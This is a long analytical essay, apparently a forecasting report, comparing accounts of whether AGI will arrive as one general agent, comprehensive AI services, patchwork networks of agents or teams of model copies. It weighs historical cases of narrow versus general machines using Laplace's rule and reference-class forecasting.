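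Tool World and Agent World differ mainly in their labour supply. Tool World's is H, the number of human workers, while Agent World's is H + ωN, where N is the number of AI agents and ω is the number of people whose work each agent can do, somewhere from 1 to 10. Agents can also become researchers, whose discoveries raise productivity for everyone. In Tool World, AI only increases each human researcher's output, by 10% to 90%.

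Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the runs, where agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce. The most important uncertainty was how many agents a given amount of computing power can support. The model's highest value for this is a thousand times its lowest.

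By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as the comparison economy, but a few runs with explosive growth account for much of this gap. At the median growth rates, 4.6% for Agent World and 2.0% for the comparison economy, it would be only about 65% larger.

The result follows largely from how Sytsma defined the two worlds, and he calls it "unsurprising". Tool World's workforce is limited by its human population, while Agent World can manufacture more workers. Sytsma also assumes that agents are perfect substitutes for people, that companies have solved the safety problems, and that the transition causes no disruption. The estimate of 0.25 from software development is very far from perfect substitution, although it describes today's tools, not the model's agents. Sytsma acknowledges that growth would probably be much lower if work required both people and AI.

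The two worlds also combine agency with generality. A driverless taxi replaces a worker but can only drive, so it fits neither. An economy with thousands of narrow agents might get much of Agent World's growth without any general machine, but we can't estimate how much from the model. The model is better evidence that companies have a strong financial reason to replace human labour than that they will do it with one kind of system.

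### Robots and software

In *Should robots be generalists or specialists?*, the roboticist Matthew Mason (2026) imagines all possible tasks as a space in which each robot covers some area. A welding robot covers a small patch, and a generalist would cover as much as a person does. He argues that specialists will remain useful even if someone builds such a generalist. This seems right for work needed in very large quantities. The break-even model counts only the cost of making a machine able to do a task, but the cost of each weld matters more to a factory that makes the same weld millions of times.

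Adding a task to a smartphone usually requires only software, so the phone is not an exception, even though it is a physical device that replaced other physical devices. A robot that already folds shirts may need different hands to scrub a pan. The table shows how each influence applies to the two kinds of machine.

| Influence | Robots and appliances | Software and AI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
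| Preparing the environment | Strongly favours narrow tools | Matters less, because agents can often use programs designed for people |
| Reliability | Usually favours narrow tools, since mistakes can break things | Mixed. On long tasks, a larger general model may be cheaper |
| Cheap components | Favours narrow tools, with a motor or chip in each | Favours small models, though often inside a general product |
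| Payment task by task | Favours narrow tools | Favours narrow tools in companies, less so for individuals |
| Shared fixed costs | Increasingly favours general robots, through pretrained models | Strongly favours general models |
| Cheap copying | Applies to a robot's software but not its body | Strongly favours general models |
| Cost of joining parts | Mixed, because general robots also need expensive integration | Favours general agents when they can do neighbouring steps |
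| Slow person in the loop | Strong for driving, weak for machines that run unattended | Strong when people have to check or connect many steps |

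## Accounts of how AGI could arrive

Researchers disagree about whether general ability will first appear in one agent, a collection of services, a network of different agents, or a team of copies. Any of these could count as AGI here, because the definition allows a group of systems. Drexler and Hanson both published their accounts by 2019, before most people had used a large language model, so we can compare these with what happened next.

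### One general agent

In the most familiar account, developers build one system that can learn almost any task and pursue goals by itself. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a case for it in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), on his blog Thinking Complete. He pointed out that humans are the only general intelligence we know of, and that each human is an agent with open-ended goals. If AI progress comes mostly from trial and error with a lot of computing power, a process similar to evolution, it may well produce a similar kind of agent.

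Ngo also argued that people use most of the same mental abilities for most tasks. If dozens of AI services all need to understand documents and make plans, it would probably be more efficient to build those abilities once, in a single system that could also pick up new tasks quickly. In the break-even model, such a system has a large shared cost and a small extra cost per task.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about the dangers of advanced AI, pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned without any human games. In remarks that Hanson quotes on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky emphasised how quickly the program improved after its makers discarded all human knowledge of Go. This is good evidence that one system can overtake centuries of human work in one field, but weak evidence that one system will do everything, because AlphaGo Zero could only play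 Go.

The later history of AI research supports the account better, because general models took over many jobs from specialised ones. However, they had little agency at first, since a person had to start every task.

Humans are also a weaker precedent for general intelligence than they seem. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) collects evidence that human expertise is surprisingly narrow. Radiologists, for example, were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. In another experiment, people read about a general who split up his army and attacked a fortress from several directions at once, then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The same idea solves both problems, but only 3 of 15 people found the solution when nobody mentioned that the story might help. Kilov concludes that AGI could be an "archipelago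 of experts", made up of millions of specialised modules with little in common.

Kilov's evidence is about what people can do after training. Ngo's argument depends more on their ability to learn: the radiologist could have become a tax lawyer instead. A collection of modules might therefore do everything people do today and still need something else to learn new jobs. A better objection to the human precedent may be that no individual can design an airliner or run a hospital alone. People do these things in organisations, so humans are a precedent for teams as well as for single agents.

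### Comprehensive AI services

Drexler (2019) proposed an alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He described general intelligence as a growing collection of AI services, which he called comprehensive AI services. Each service does a bounded task with limited time and resources, but it can still be extremely capable. A translation service might know a great deal about history, psychology and engineering, because all of that helps with difficult texts, but it would use the knowledge only to translate and would have no further goal when it finished.

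A fixed collection of services would not be general, since somebody could always ask for something new. Drexler answered that developing new services is itself a service. Suppose a hospital wants AI to read a new kind of scan. One service could interpret the request and ask the doctors what they need, and another could suggest a design. Others could train the new system, test it and monitor it in use. The collection would then have a new ability without any system in it having modified itself.

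The same process could speed up AI research. AI research consists of human tasks, so if AI can gradually automate human tasks, it can gradually automate AI research. In 2019 researchers had programs that searched for better network designs and training methods, though people still had to decide which options to search. As more of these tasks became automatic, each improvement in the tools would help produce further improvements.

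Drexler saw agents as products of AI development, not as what drives it. A company might use automated research to make a driving agent, but the agent in the car would not have to redesign itself. The company could train a better version on experience from millions of miles of driving and test it before release. Drexler thought that anyone able to build a self-modifying general agent could more easily use the same technology to provide services, and so would have little reason to build the agent.

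Drexler drew his historical evidence mainly from ordinary software engineering, in which people build complicated products from components with clearly defined functions. The AI products of 2019 also fitted his account well, since companies offered translation, image recognition and search separately. But he was partly recommending this approach as safer, and only his forecast can be checked against history.

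### Objections to the services account

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that end-to-end training, in which one network learns to get from the raw input to the final output without engineers dividing the work into stages, usually beats a structured design. It had already done so in computer vision and language, and Shah thought the same was happening in robotics. Hanson quotes him in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a later post on Overcoming Bias. Shah agreed that services would probably come first, because structured approaches need less computing power, but he expected a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. On this forecast, narrow services come first and one agent later takes over most of their tasks, and AI research has so far followed that pattern fairly closely.

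Ngo added that many tasks are hard to divide. While writing about Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, and that impression changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could do the understanding and pass it to another to do the writing. He accepted that an AGI might have separate parts, but he objected to requiring that people choose or understand what each part does, because he thought a system that learns its own structure would probably work better. If the parts don't need understandable jobs, he argued, each lobe of the human brain could be called a service.

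Something also has to choose the services and combine them. Ngo thought this coordinator would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to carry out long plans, making it much like the general agent Drexler hoped to avoid. Drexler expected coordination to be another bounded service. The protein design projects of 2026 give each view some support. The coordinator was Claude, a general model, as Ngo would have expected, but people gave it one goal and a limited computing budget for each target, which is close to what Drexler had in mind.

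Bounded tasks can also slow a project down. Peter McCluskey, whom Overcoming Bias also quotes, gave the example of a project to cure cancer. Drexler would want people to divide it into smaller goals and check that each was acceptable. McCluskey guessed that this might delay a cure by hours or by months, compared with an agent that did everything itself. If the delay were months, people would have a strong reason to use the agent, as Gwern's argument about slow human review would predict.

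Drexler returned to his report after the release of GPT-4 and still thought its general picture was right. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models had shown that one general technology could provide many of them. He argued that this made specialisation easier, because a developer could adapt a general model to a narrow role with some extra training or just a prompt. He also conceded that general agents now seemed easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them.

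The update makes the services account more realistic but harder to test, because almost any AI product fits if a general model with a narrow prompt counts as a service. The account's remaining distinctive claim is that people will mostly want AI to finish particular tasks and will have little use for an agent with an open-ended goal. Personal agents such as Muse and Dots are a difficult case for this claim, since each errand ends but the agent keeps looking for more.

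### Many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson based his account on the history of innovation. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he said most innovation consists of "lots of little things", with a few bigger ones. His example was the performance of the world's best locomotive at each date since about 1800. The graph has some jumps, but even the biggest make up a small share of the total improvement. Large ideas also tend to need many smaller ones before they work. If AI is similar, no team is likely to leap far ahead of the others, and the effects of powerful AI will be spread across the world.

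Hanson also thought that most of the value in tools comes from the more specific ones, and that intelligence would turn out to be a large set of tools, none of them fully general. He noted that AI still couldn't match insects, and he thought their intelligence lay largely in doing many small things reliably in complicated surroundings.

These claims concern the size of an innovation, meaning how much progress arrives in a single step, and the breadth of a service, meaning how many tasks one product does. The two can vary independently. Overcoming Bias uses "lumpiness" for both, but attributes the argument about breadth to Drexler.

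| | Narrow product | Broad product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Many small innovations** | Robot vacuums | Smartphones, after decades of improvements to screens, batteries and chips |
| **One large innovation** | AlphaGo Zero | The single agent that Yudkowsky feared |

So Hanson could be right that progress comes in small steps even if the steps lead to one very general product.

He compared the breadth of AI services with that of companies. Most economists now think that firms have good reasons to stay smaller than the few enormous ones Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels expected capitalism to produce. A firm tends to do work itself if the work needs close coordination with its main decisions or would be hard to write a contract for. Otherwise it can buy from a specialist. Similar reasoning applies to a general AI model. It can easily use a specialised model to predict the shape of a protein, because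 the request is simple to specify, but handing over the planning of the whole project would be much harder.

Hanson named some evidence that would change his mind. If a few breakthroughs matter unusually much in machine learning, they should receive an unusually large share of its citations. Researchers had found that citations follow nearly the same pattern in most fields, after adjusting for each field's average, so Hanson proposed checking whether recent machine-learning papers departed from that pattern. He also said that two very large advances in a row would be stronger evidence than AlphaGo Zero alone. He compared AlphaGo Zero to a single big earthquake, which shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often big earthquakes happen.

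The citation test may not be very sensitive. Researchers tend to cite papers that already have many citations, which could produce the same pattern whether or not a field has huge breakthroughs. Hanson acknowledged a related problem, that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field and not on the size of its contribution, though he thought this unlikely.

A reader of his blog raised an objection that may be more serious. Many small advances went into the first nuclear bomb. None of them produced a nuclear explosion by itself, but together they raised the largest yield from zero to about 22 kilotons. AI could have similar thresholds. If AI can do 19 of a job's 20 steps, a person still has to be there. One more small improvement could remove the need for that person and greatly change the workplace.

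Since 2019, language models have improved through a long series of versions, and several companies now have general models of broadly similar ability, which fits Hanson's view of innovation. But general models now do most of the automated work in language, mathematics and code, where he expected specific tools to provide most of the value. He also told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That now looks far too long, mainly because he overestimated how much work remained, not because he misjudged the size of the steps.

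### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) applies Drexler's idea to AI agents. Its patchwork AGI hypothesis is that general ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general alone. The agents would have different skills and tools, and would pass work to whichever agent could do it best.

Their worked example is a financial analysis report:

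1. Agent A receives the request and divides up the work.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D writes and runs code to find trends in the figures.
5. Agent A combines the results into a report.

No agent in the example can produce the report alone, but the group can. With enough agents of enough different kinds, the network might be able to do nearly any intellectual task.

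The hypothesis also applies the cost argument for small models to a whole economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect demand for cheaper models to support many specialised agents, along with software that sends each task to a suitable one.

Agents also need communication protocols to find each other and exchange work. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects AI systems to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol connects agents to other agents. If every pair of agents needed its own connection, 100 agents would need 4,950 connections. With a common protocol, they need only 100 implementations, one for each agent. In the break-even model, this lowers the cost of joining separate tools. Avoiding that cost had been one of the main advantages of a general machine.

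The historical comparison is with electricity and information technology. Companies had to reorganise before they got much benefit from either, and measured productivity could fall before it rose. Tomašev and colleagues think the network of agents will stay sparse if agents remain difficult to connect, but could become complex very quickly if that difficulty nearly disappears.

A patchwork AGI might not have an arrival date, because nobody releases a whole network at once. Developers therefore couldn't test it before release, as they can with a single model. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. Observers could track the hardest tasks that the best groups complete, how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters of agents exchange a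 lot of information. If ability grows gradually, the trend may be more informative than any threshold. But a better program for assigning tasks could suddenly make the network more capable without any improvement in the agents.

The network might also include people. If the agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs, such as inspecting a building, the result would still count as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, according to the paper. That would reverse the usual arrangement, in which people connect a bundle of narrow tools.

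Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer mathematical support for combining specialists. They suppose there are K kinds of task. A single model has to learn in a space with D dimensions, roughly the number of ways its inputs can vary, while each specialist learns in a smaller space with at most d dimensions. Leaving out constants, the single model's error after N training examples is N^(−1/D), and the specialists' total error is K × N^(−1/d).

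Suppose K is 10, D is 20 and d is 5. With 100 million examples, the single model's error is about 0.40 and the specialists' is about 0.25. With fewer than about 4.6 million examples, the specialists do worse because their errors add up.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions that almost every task goes to the right specialist and that the single model gains nothing from what the tasks have in common. Pretraining works largely because tasks have a lot in common, so the calculation leaves out the main advantage of general models.

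The financial example has a similar weakness. Agents B, C and D differ mainly in their tools, and a developer could give all the tools to one agent. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could handle only software tasks that would take a person less than three hours, so dividing the work made sense. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a network is useful only for tasks that the best single agent still cannot do.

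Agents may also be poor at working as equals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that they cooperate efficiently when one agent can use another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but have trouble working as long-lived peers with separate goals and no hierarchy. The financial example should therefore work, because Agent A is in charge, but a market of independent agents seems further off.

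### Copies of one model

The most impressive AI teams of 2026 were not made up of specialist systems. On 4 September Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in 1995, in 129 pages, but nobody had translated the whole argument into a form a computer could check.

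Dozens of agents, all running the same internal Anthropic model and directed by one researcher, formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), they wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a programming language for checkable proofs, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been working on his own formalisation. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, he congratulated Anthropic and noted that its agents had followed an older version of the argument than the one he was using.

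The agents failed in their early attempts because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Agents could look up which statements still needed a proof, and many could work at the same time because each statement was in a separate file.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, November 2026) described a second run with 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers. They had only general tools, including a shared database for claiming tasks and leaving notes, with no specialised platform and no researcher steering them. The team finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first team, and its proof was a seventh as long. But it had a considerable head start, because Anthropic supplied a list of 60 statements to prove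 and 47 smaller results from the first proof.

A team like this differs from a single agent in the usual sense because each copy had its own workspace and saw only part of the project. The team could therefore fail through poor coordination even if every member was capable. The members were not specialists either, since their roles came from their instructions and any helper could have been the lead. If Agents A to D in the financial example were copies of one model, the work would still be divided four ways, but Agent B could take over the filings if Agent C stopped.

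This combination is unusual in the history of automation. A factory cannot turn a welding installation into a packing installation by sending it a message. Waymo's cars are a closer precedent because thousands of them run the same driving software, but each car makes its own trip rather than doing part of a larger job. Copies of a general model provide the benefits of dividing work without the need to build a different machine for each part.

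Using many copies of a model works outside mathematics too. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler was 100,000 lines long, cost $20,000 and could compile the Linux operating system's kernel.

Both projects were well suited to a team of copies, though. Engineers can test a compiler by running it, and Lean rejects any proof with a gap, so a mistake by one copy was unlikely to survive. In work without such a check, copies may all make the same mistakes, so agreement among a thousand of them would be much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand independent opinions. Ngo's difficulty also remains, because a judgement about whether a research programme is worth pursuing may not divide into parts the way a proof divides into statements.

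### How fast organisations change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) focus more on what happens after AGI arrives than on the form it takes. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think people and organisations will determine how fast that transformation happens. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. The authors don't treat such delays as permanent, and want to know how trials could become faster without becoming less safe.

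In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, general-purpose technologies that they count as "normal" however large their effects. This view is compatible with every account above, because a single agent, a patchwork or a team of copies could have the abilities of AGI years before most organisations use them.

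Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. If the gap lasts, results like the Fermat proof will make AI look closer to doing most intellectual work than it is. It may close, though, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

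The main objection is that AI might not have to wait for existing organisations to adapt. Tomašev and colleagues mention fully automated firms, which could start without old departments, habits or software. Such a firm would still need customers, permits and sometimes clinical trials, but it could avoid much of the reorganisation that slowed the adoption of electricity. Individuals can also move faster than companies. For example, millions of people set up Muse accounts within weeks.

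### What each account predicts

Several of these accounts could be true at once. For example, small innovations could produce a general model, copies of it could work as a team, and the team could call specialised services. The table therefore lists each account's most distinctive prediction and what would count against the account.

| Account | Distinctive prediction | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
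| One general agent | One agent can do nearly all intellectual work before any group of AI systems can. | Groups keep doing important work that the best single agent cannot. |
| Comprehensive AI services | AI research becomes largely automatic through bounded tasks, and customers have little use for agents with open-ended goals. | Open-ended agents take over research or business because they do it better. |
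| Many small innovations | No developer gets far ahead through one discovery, and specific tools provide most of the value. | One discovery gives a single developer a large and lasting lead, or general products provide most of the value. |
| Patchwork AGI | Better connections between different agents produce general ability, even without a better model, and nobody can date its arrival. | One model with all the tools does as well as the network. |
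| Copies of one model | Adding copies of the best general model extends what it can do, and replacing them with different specialists gains little. | Extra copies stop helping on work that is hard to divide or check. |
| Organisations set the pace | AI has the abilities of AGI for years before it does most of the work. | Most work changes hands soon after AI becomes able to do it. |

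## How far the record should move a forecast

The table below combines the scoring sheets. Offices and vehicles have two rows each because their parts scored differently.

| Case and promise | What took over first | Tasks the leading product covers | Who joins the pieces | Absorbed later? | Narrow first | Narrow still |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Housework: a robot maid by 1976 | Household appliances | One or two | The household | No | Yes | Yes |
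| Factories: a universal machine, no date | Specialised machines, then single-task arms | Usually one | Integrators and engineers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Devices: a desktop terminal by 1995 | Typewriters, word processors, cameras | Nearly all | The user | Yes | Yes | No |
| Programs: an assistant by about 2011 | Word processors, spreadsheets, databases | Agents attempt most, with unknown reliability | Staff, increasingly an agent | Partly | Yes | Yes |
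| Aircraft: a Pilot's Associate, planned in 1983 | Autopilots, automatic landing | One or a few | Pilots | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cars: a self-navigating vehicle by about 1990 | Driver assistance | Nearly all, in mapped areas | The driver, or software in a taxi | Partly | Yes | Mixed |
| AI research: machines that do any human work by 1985 | Expert systems and other separate programs | Most that need no body | Engineers, now often a general model | Mostly | Yes | No |

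Every row has a yes for "narrow first". For "narrow still", a yes counts as 1 and a mixed answer as 0.5. The two office rows average 0.5 and the two vehicle rows average 0.75. Counting each pair as one case gives a total of 3.25 out of 5. Counting all seven rows separately gives 4.5 out of 7, almost the same proportion.

For a forecast about AI, "narrow first" means that narrow AI tools take over much of people's remaining intellectual work before any general system does. "Narrow still" means that narrow tools do most of the automated intellectual work once AGI exists.

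The probabilities below are probably too high as estimates of the chance that AGI itself will arrive as a bundle. The bundles in the record did much of the work and left the rest to people, whereas AGI has to do nearly all of it. The smartphone, the driverless taxi and the language model came closest to covering everything they were supposed to, and each is a single product.

### Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule of succession turns a count into a probability. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule gives it a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) on the next trial. It assumes that every underlying rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Five out of five gives 6/7, or 0.86. For "narrow still", 3.25 out of 5 gives 4.25/7, or 0.61, though Laplace did not design the rule for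 fractions of a success.

In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson showed how the rule can go wrong. If each of the 64 years after AI research began in 1956 counts as a failed attempt to build AGI, the rule gives a 20% chance of success by 2036. Davidson's central estimate at the time was 8%. The main problem was that the rule starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year.

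Starting at 50% is more reasonable when the choice is between narrow and general, but it is still an assumption. Adding only half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure gives 0.92 and 0.63.

### Choosing the reference class

These probabilities also depend on which cases count as similar to AGI. This is the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that it affects every major interpretation of probability, including those that treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief.

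The table has the same problem. Housework, factories, aircraft and cars all involve machines that move things, and they score 3.5 out of 4 on "narrow still", which gives a probability of 0.75 under Laplace's rule. Devices, programs and AI research mainly involve information, and they score 1 out of 3, which gives 0.40. The second group seems closer to AGI, which is about intellectual work, but it has only three members.

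Better statistics probably won't settle which reference class to use. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. *Multitudinous outside views* argues that a forecaster needs some idea of what counts as similar before looking up how often similar events happen.

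### Linked cases and missing cases

The five cases are also not independent. Home robots, factory arms and driverless cars all needed software that could cope with unfamiliar objects and places. Office assistants and early AI programs both needed a way to acquire broad knowledge without people entering it by hand. It may be more accurate to say that two missing technologies held back general machines than to count five separate losses to narrow tools.

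A standard formula estimates how many independent cases a set of correlated cases is equivalent to. It divides the number of cases, n, by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. With five cases and a correlation of 0.375, the result is two. If the proportion of cases supporting each claim stays the same, Laplace's rule then gives 3/4, or 0.75, for "narrow first" and 2.3/4, or 0.575, for "narrow still". Nobody has measured the correlation, but even if the five cases counted as only one, the results would be 0.67 and 0.55.

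Selection bias is harder to correct. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, noticed that people tend to list famous successes or famous failures depending on whether they think long-range forecasting works. The robot maid is a famous failure. The press, by contrast, praised Asimov's 1964 forecasts on the basis of a few examples, but Holden Karnofsky reports on his blog, Cold Takes, that Asimov got only about half of his long-range predictions right.

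The record is also biased because each case starts with a promise, so it can miss general machines that nobody promised. Suppose a wider search found two cases in which a general machine came first and kept most of the work. The scores would fall to 5 out of 7 and 3.25 out of 7, and Laplace's rule would give 0.67 and 0.47.

### How past technology forecasts fared

An invention that misses its forecast date may still arrive, though people often treat a late invention as an impossible one. How much a missed date should count against general machines depends on how often technology forecasts miss their dates.

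Several studies have checked old forecasts. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) examines predictions by Americans. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports eight judges' ratings of 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by 2000. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) compares forecasting methods, and *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) extends that work to forecasts made at least ten years ahead. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports how ten army scientists judged predictions from the 1990s about 2020.

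| Study | Forecasts | What counts as right | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or on the way | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | A good average rating from the judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts, 11 or more years ahead | Close to the predicted date | 14% |
| Mullins | 128 technology forecasts, 10 or more years ahead | Close to the predicted date | 37% |
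| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies expected by 2020 | A tested system, a product on sale or experimental use | 76% on average |

Much of the variation probably comes from different definitions of success. Fye and Mullins counted a forecast as right only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1964 about 1985 would be right if the event happened between about 1979 and 1991. Kott and Perconti were more generous. They counted a technology if one company anywhere was selling it, and they gave partial credit.

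The RAND study that predicted household robots did badly under the stricter rule. Mullins found that only about one in six of its 61 checkable forecasts was right. But some of its predictions were too vague to judge fairly. One of Muehlhauser's examples is its forecast of "many menial robot services" by 2000, which leaves unclear how many would be enough and what counts as menial.

General machines don't seem to have missed their dates unusually often. Five promises in the combined table have dates, and only Pake's desktop terminal arrived roughly on time. If each had the 37% chance of success that Mullins found for technology forecasts, there would be at most one success about 39% of the time. So the missed dates alone are very weak evidence that general machines are harder to predict or build than other inventions.

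A missed date doesn't mean that a technology will never work, as driverless cars show. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023) reports that *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) reviewed 31 predictions about self-driving by people in the industry, and that all 27 whose dates had passed were wrong. Yet Waymo was already carrying passengers without drivers by then.

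Albright's judges had a separate grade, "Not Yet", for predictions that might still come true, but the scoring rules for our five cases have no such grade. "Narrow first" doesn't need one, since the order of past events can't change, but "narrow still" describes only the present, so its score can change. The same cases would have scored about 4.5 out of 5 in 2005, before smartphones, driverless taxis and modern language models, and every change since then has been towards general products.

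Treating housework and factories as unfinished and leaving them out of "narrow still" overcorrects, because it removes the cases in which narrow tools have lasted longest. The remaining cases score 1.25 out of 3, for which Laplace's rule gives 0.45.

### Combining the record with present evidence

History is only part of the evidence. Let h be the probability from the historical record, q the probability someone would give after looking only at present AI, and r the chance that AI belongs with the historical cases. The combined forecast is:

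r·h + (1 − r)·q

This is a simple form of reference class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes the method as moving a forecaster's best guess towards the average for similar projects. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist whose work with Amos Tversky led to the method, described a team he joined to write a school curriculum. The team expected to need about two years. One member then recalled that similar teams had taken seven to ten years, and that about 40% had never finished. Kahneman's team finished in eight years.

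For h, the figures that treat the five cases as two seem the most reasonable: 0.75 for "narrow first" and 0.575 for "narrow still". The links between the cases are fairly clear, while the other corrections are more speculative. If r is 0.5 and q is 0.3, the forecast for "narrow first" is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.525, and the forecast for "narrow still" is 0.4375. The record therefore raises a 30% estimate by about 22 percentage points for "narrow first" and 14 for "narrow still".

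The example uses one value of q for both halves for simplicity, but a reader may want to use two. The next table shows the forecasts for "narrow first" and "narrow still", in that order, under other assumptions.

| | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **r = 0.2** | 0.23 / 0.20 | 0.39 / 0.36 | 0.55 / 0.52 |
| **r = 0.5** | 0.43 / 0.34 | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.63 / 0.54 |
| **r = 0.8** | 0.62 / 0.48 | 0.66 / 0.52 | 0.70 / 0.56 |

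From the middle of the table, raising q by 0.1 adds 0.05 to either forecast. Raising r by 0.1 adds 0.045 to "narrow first" but less than 0.03 to "narrow still". However, people could reasonably disagree more about r than about q. Across the range in the table, r changes the "narrow first" forecast by 0.27 and q changes it by 0.20. For "narrow still", q matters slightly more because the historical figure is closer to 0.3.

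The exact historical count matters less than either of these. Using the uncorrected 0.86 instead of 0.75 would raise the central forecast for "narrow first" by only about 0.05.

The forecast somewhat double counts AI research, which is part of h and also affects q. The other four cases score 4 out of 4 on "narrow first" and 3.25 out of 4 on "narrow still". Treating those four as two independent cases leaves "narrow first" at 0.75 and raises "narrow still" to 0.66, which would move the central forecast for "narrow still" from 0.44 to 0.48.

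### What present AI suggests

An estimate of 0.3 for q is a judgement. General models already do most of the automated work with language, mathematics and code, which suggests that q is low. Companies still buy hundreds of specialised programs, and some specialised science models remain better than general ones, so q shouldn't be close to zero.

Experts might have given a higher number a few years ago. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) surveyed them about five scenarios, some similar to Drexler's services and others closer to AGI, and they expected the narrower scenarios first. But this only weakly supports the services account, because a system that can do everything can also do any narrower job, so the narrower milestone can't come after the general one.

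Forecasters have also underestimated general models. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, including superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI then made on four tests, and specialists gave 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

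The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the machines captured about 0.01 million. Four AI tests and two climate technologies are a small sample, but the errors are consistent with the difference between software and physical machines in our cases.

### Does AI belong with the earlier cases?

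The best reason for a low r is transfer. Washing machines and expert systems had little or none, whereas a language model can apply much of what it has learned to many different tasks. If narrow tools succeeded mainly because earlier machines lacked transfer, their success may be weak evidence about machines that have it.

The record of forecasts gives some further support for treating software separately. Kott and Perconti found that forecasts were 87% accurate on average for information technologies and 65% for physical ones. Albright found that about 80% of forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in other fields. He suggested that the trend was already visible in 1967 because computing had been improving steadily. These findings are about how predictable software is rather than how general it will be, but they are a reason not to assume that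 software and machines develop in the same way.

There are also good reasons for a high r. Even if a model can learn a new task, people still have to equip a robot for each job, and connect and check new systems in an organisation.

The Gradient argues that much of what people know is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down and experts may not be able to explain it. A good cook, for example, knows more than is in the recipe. If somebody has to collect this knowledge one job at a time, narrow tools could become useful again for the same reason that expert systems were. But a general agent working in thousands of offices could collect it for many jobs at once.

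Some of The Gradient's evidence is now out of date. It quoted Allyn-Feuer and Sanders as saying that engineers had "comprehensively failed" to make AI drivers, and suggested that language models might soon reach the limits of their data and computing power. Its argument about organisations has held up better. It pointed out that London still employed Underground drivers decades after the technology existed to replace some or all of them.

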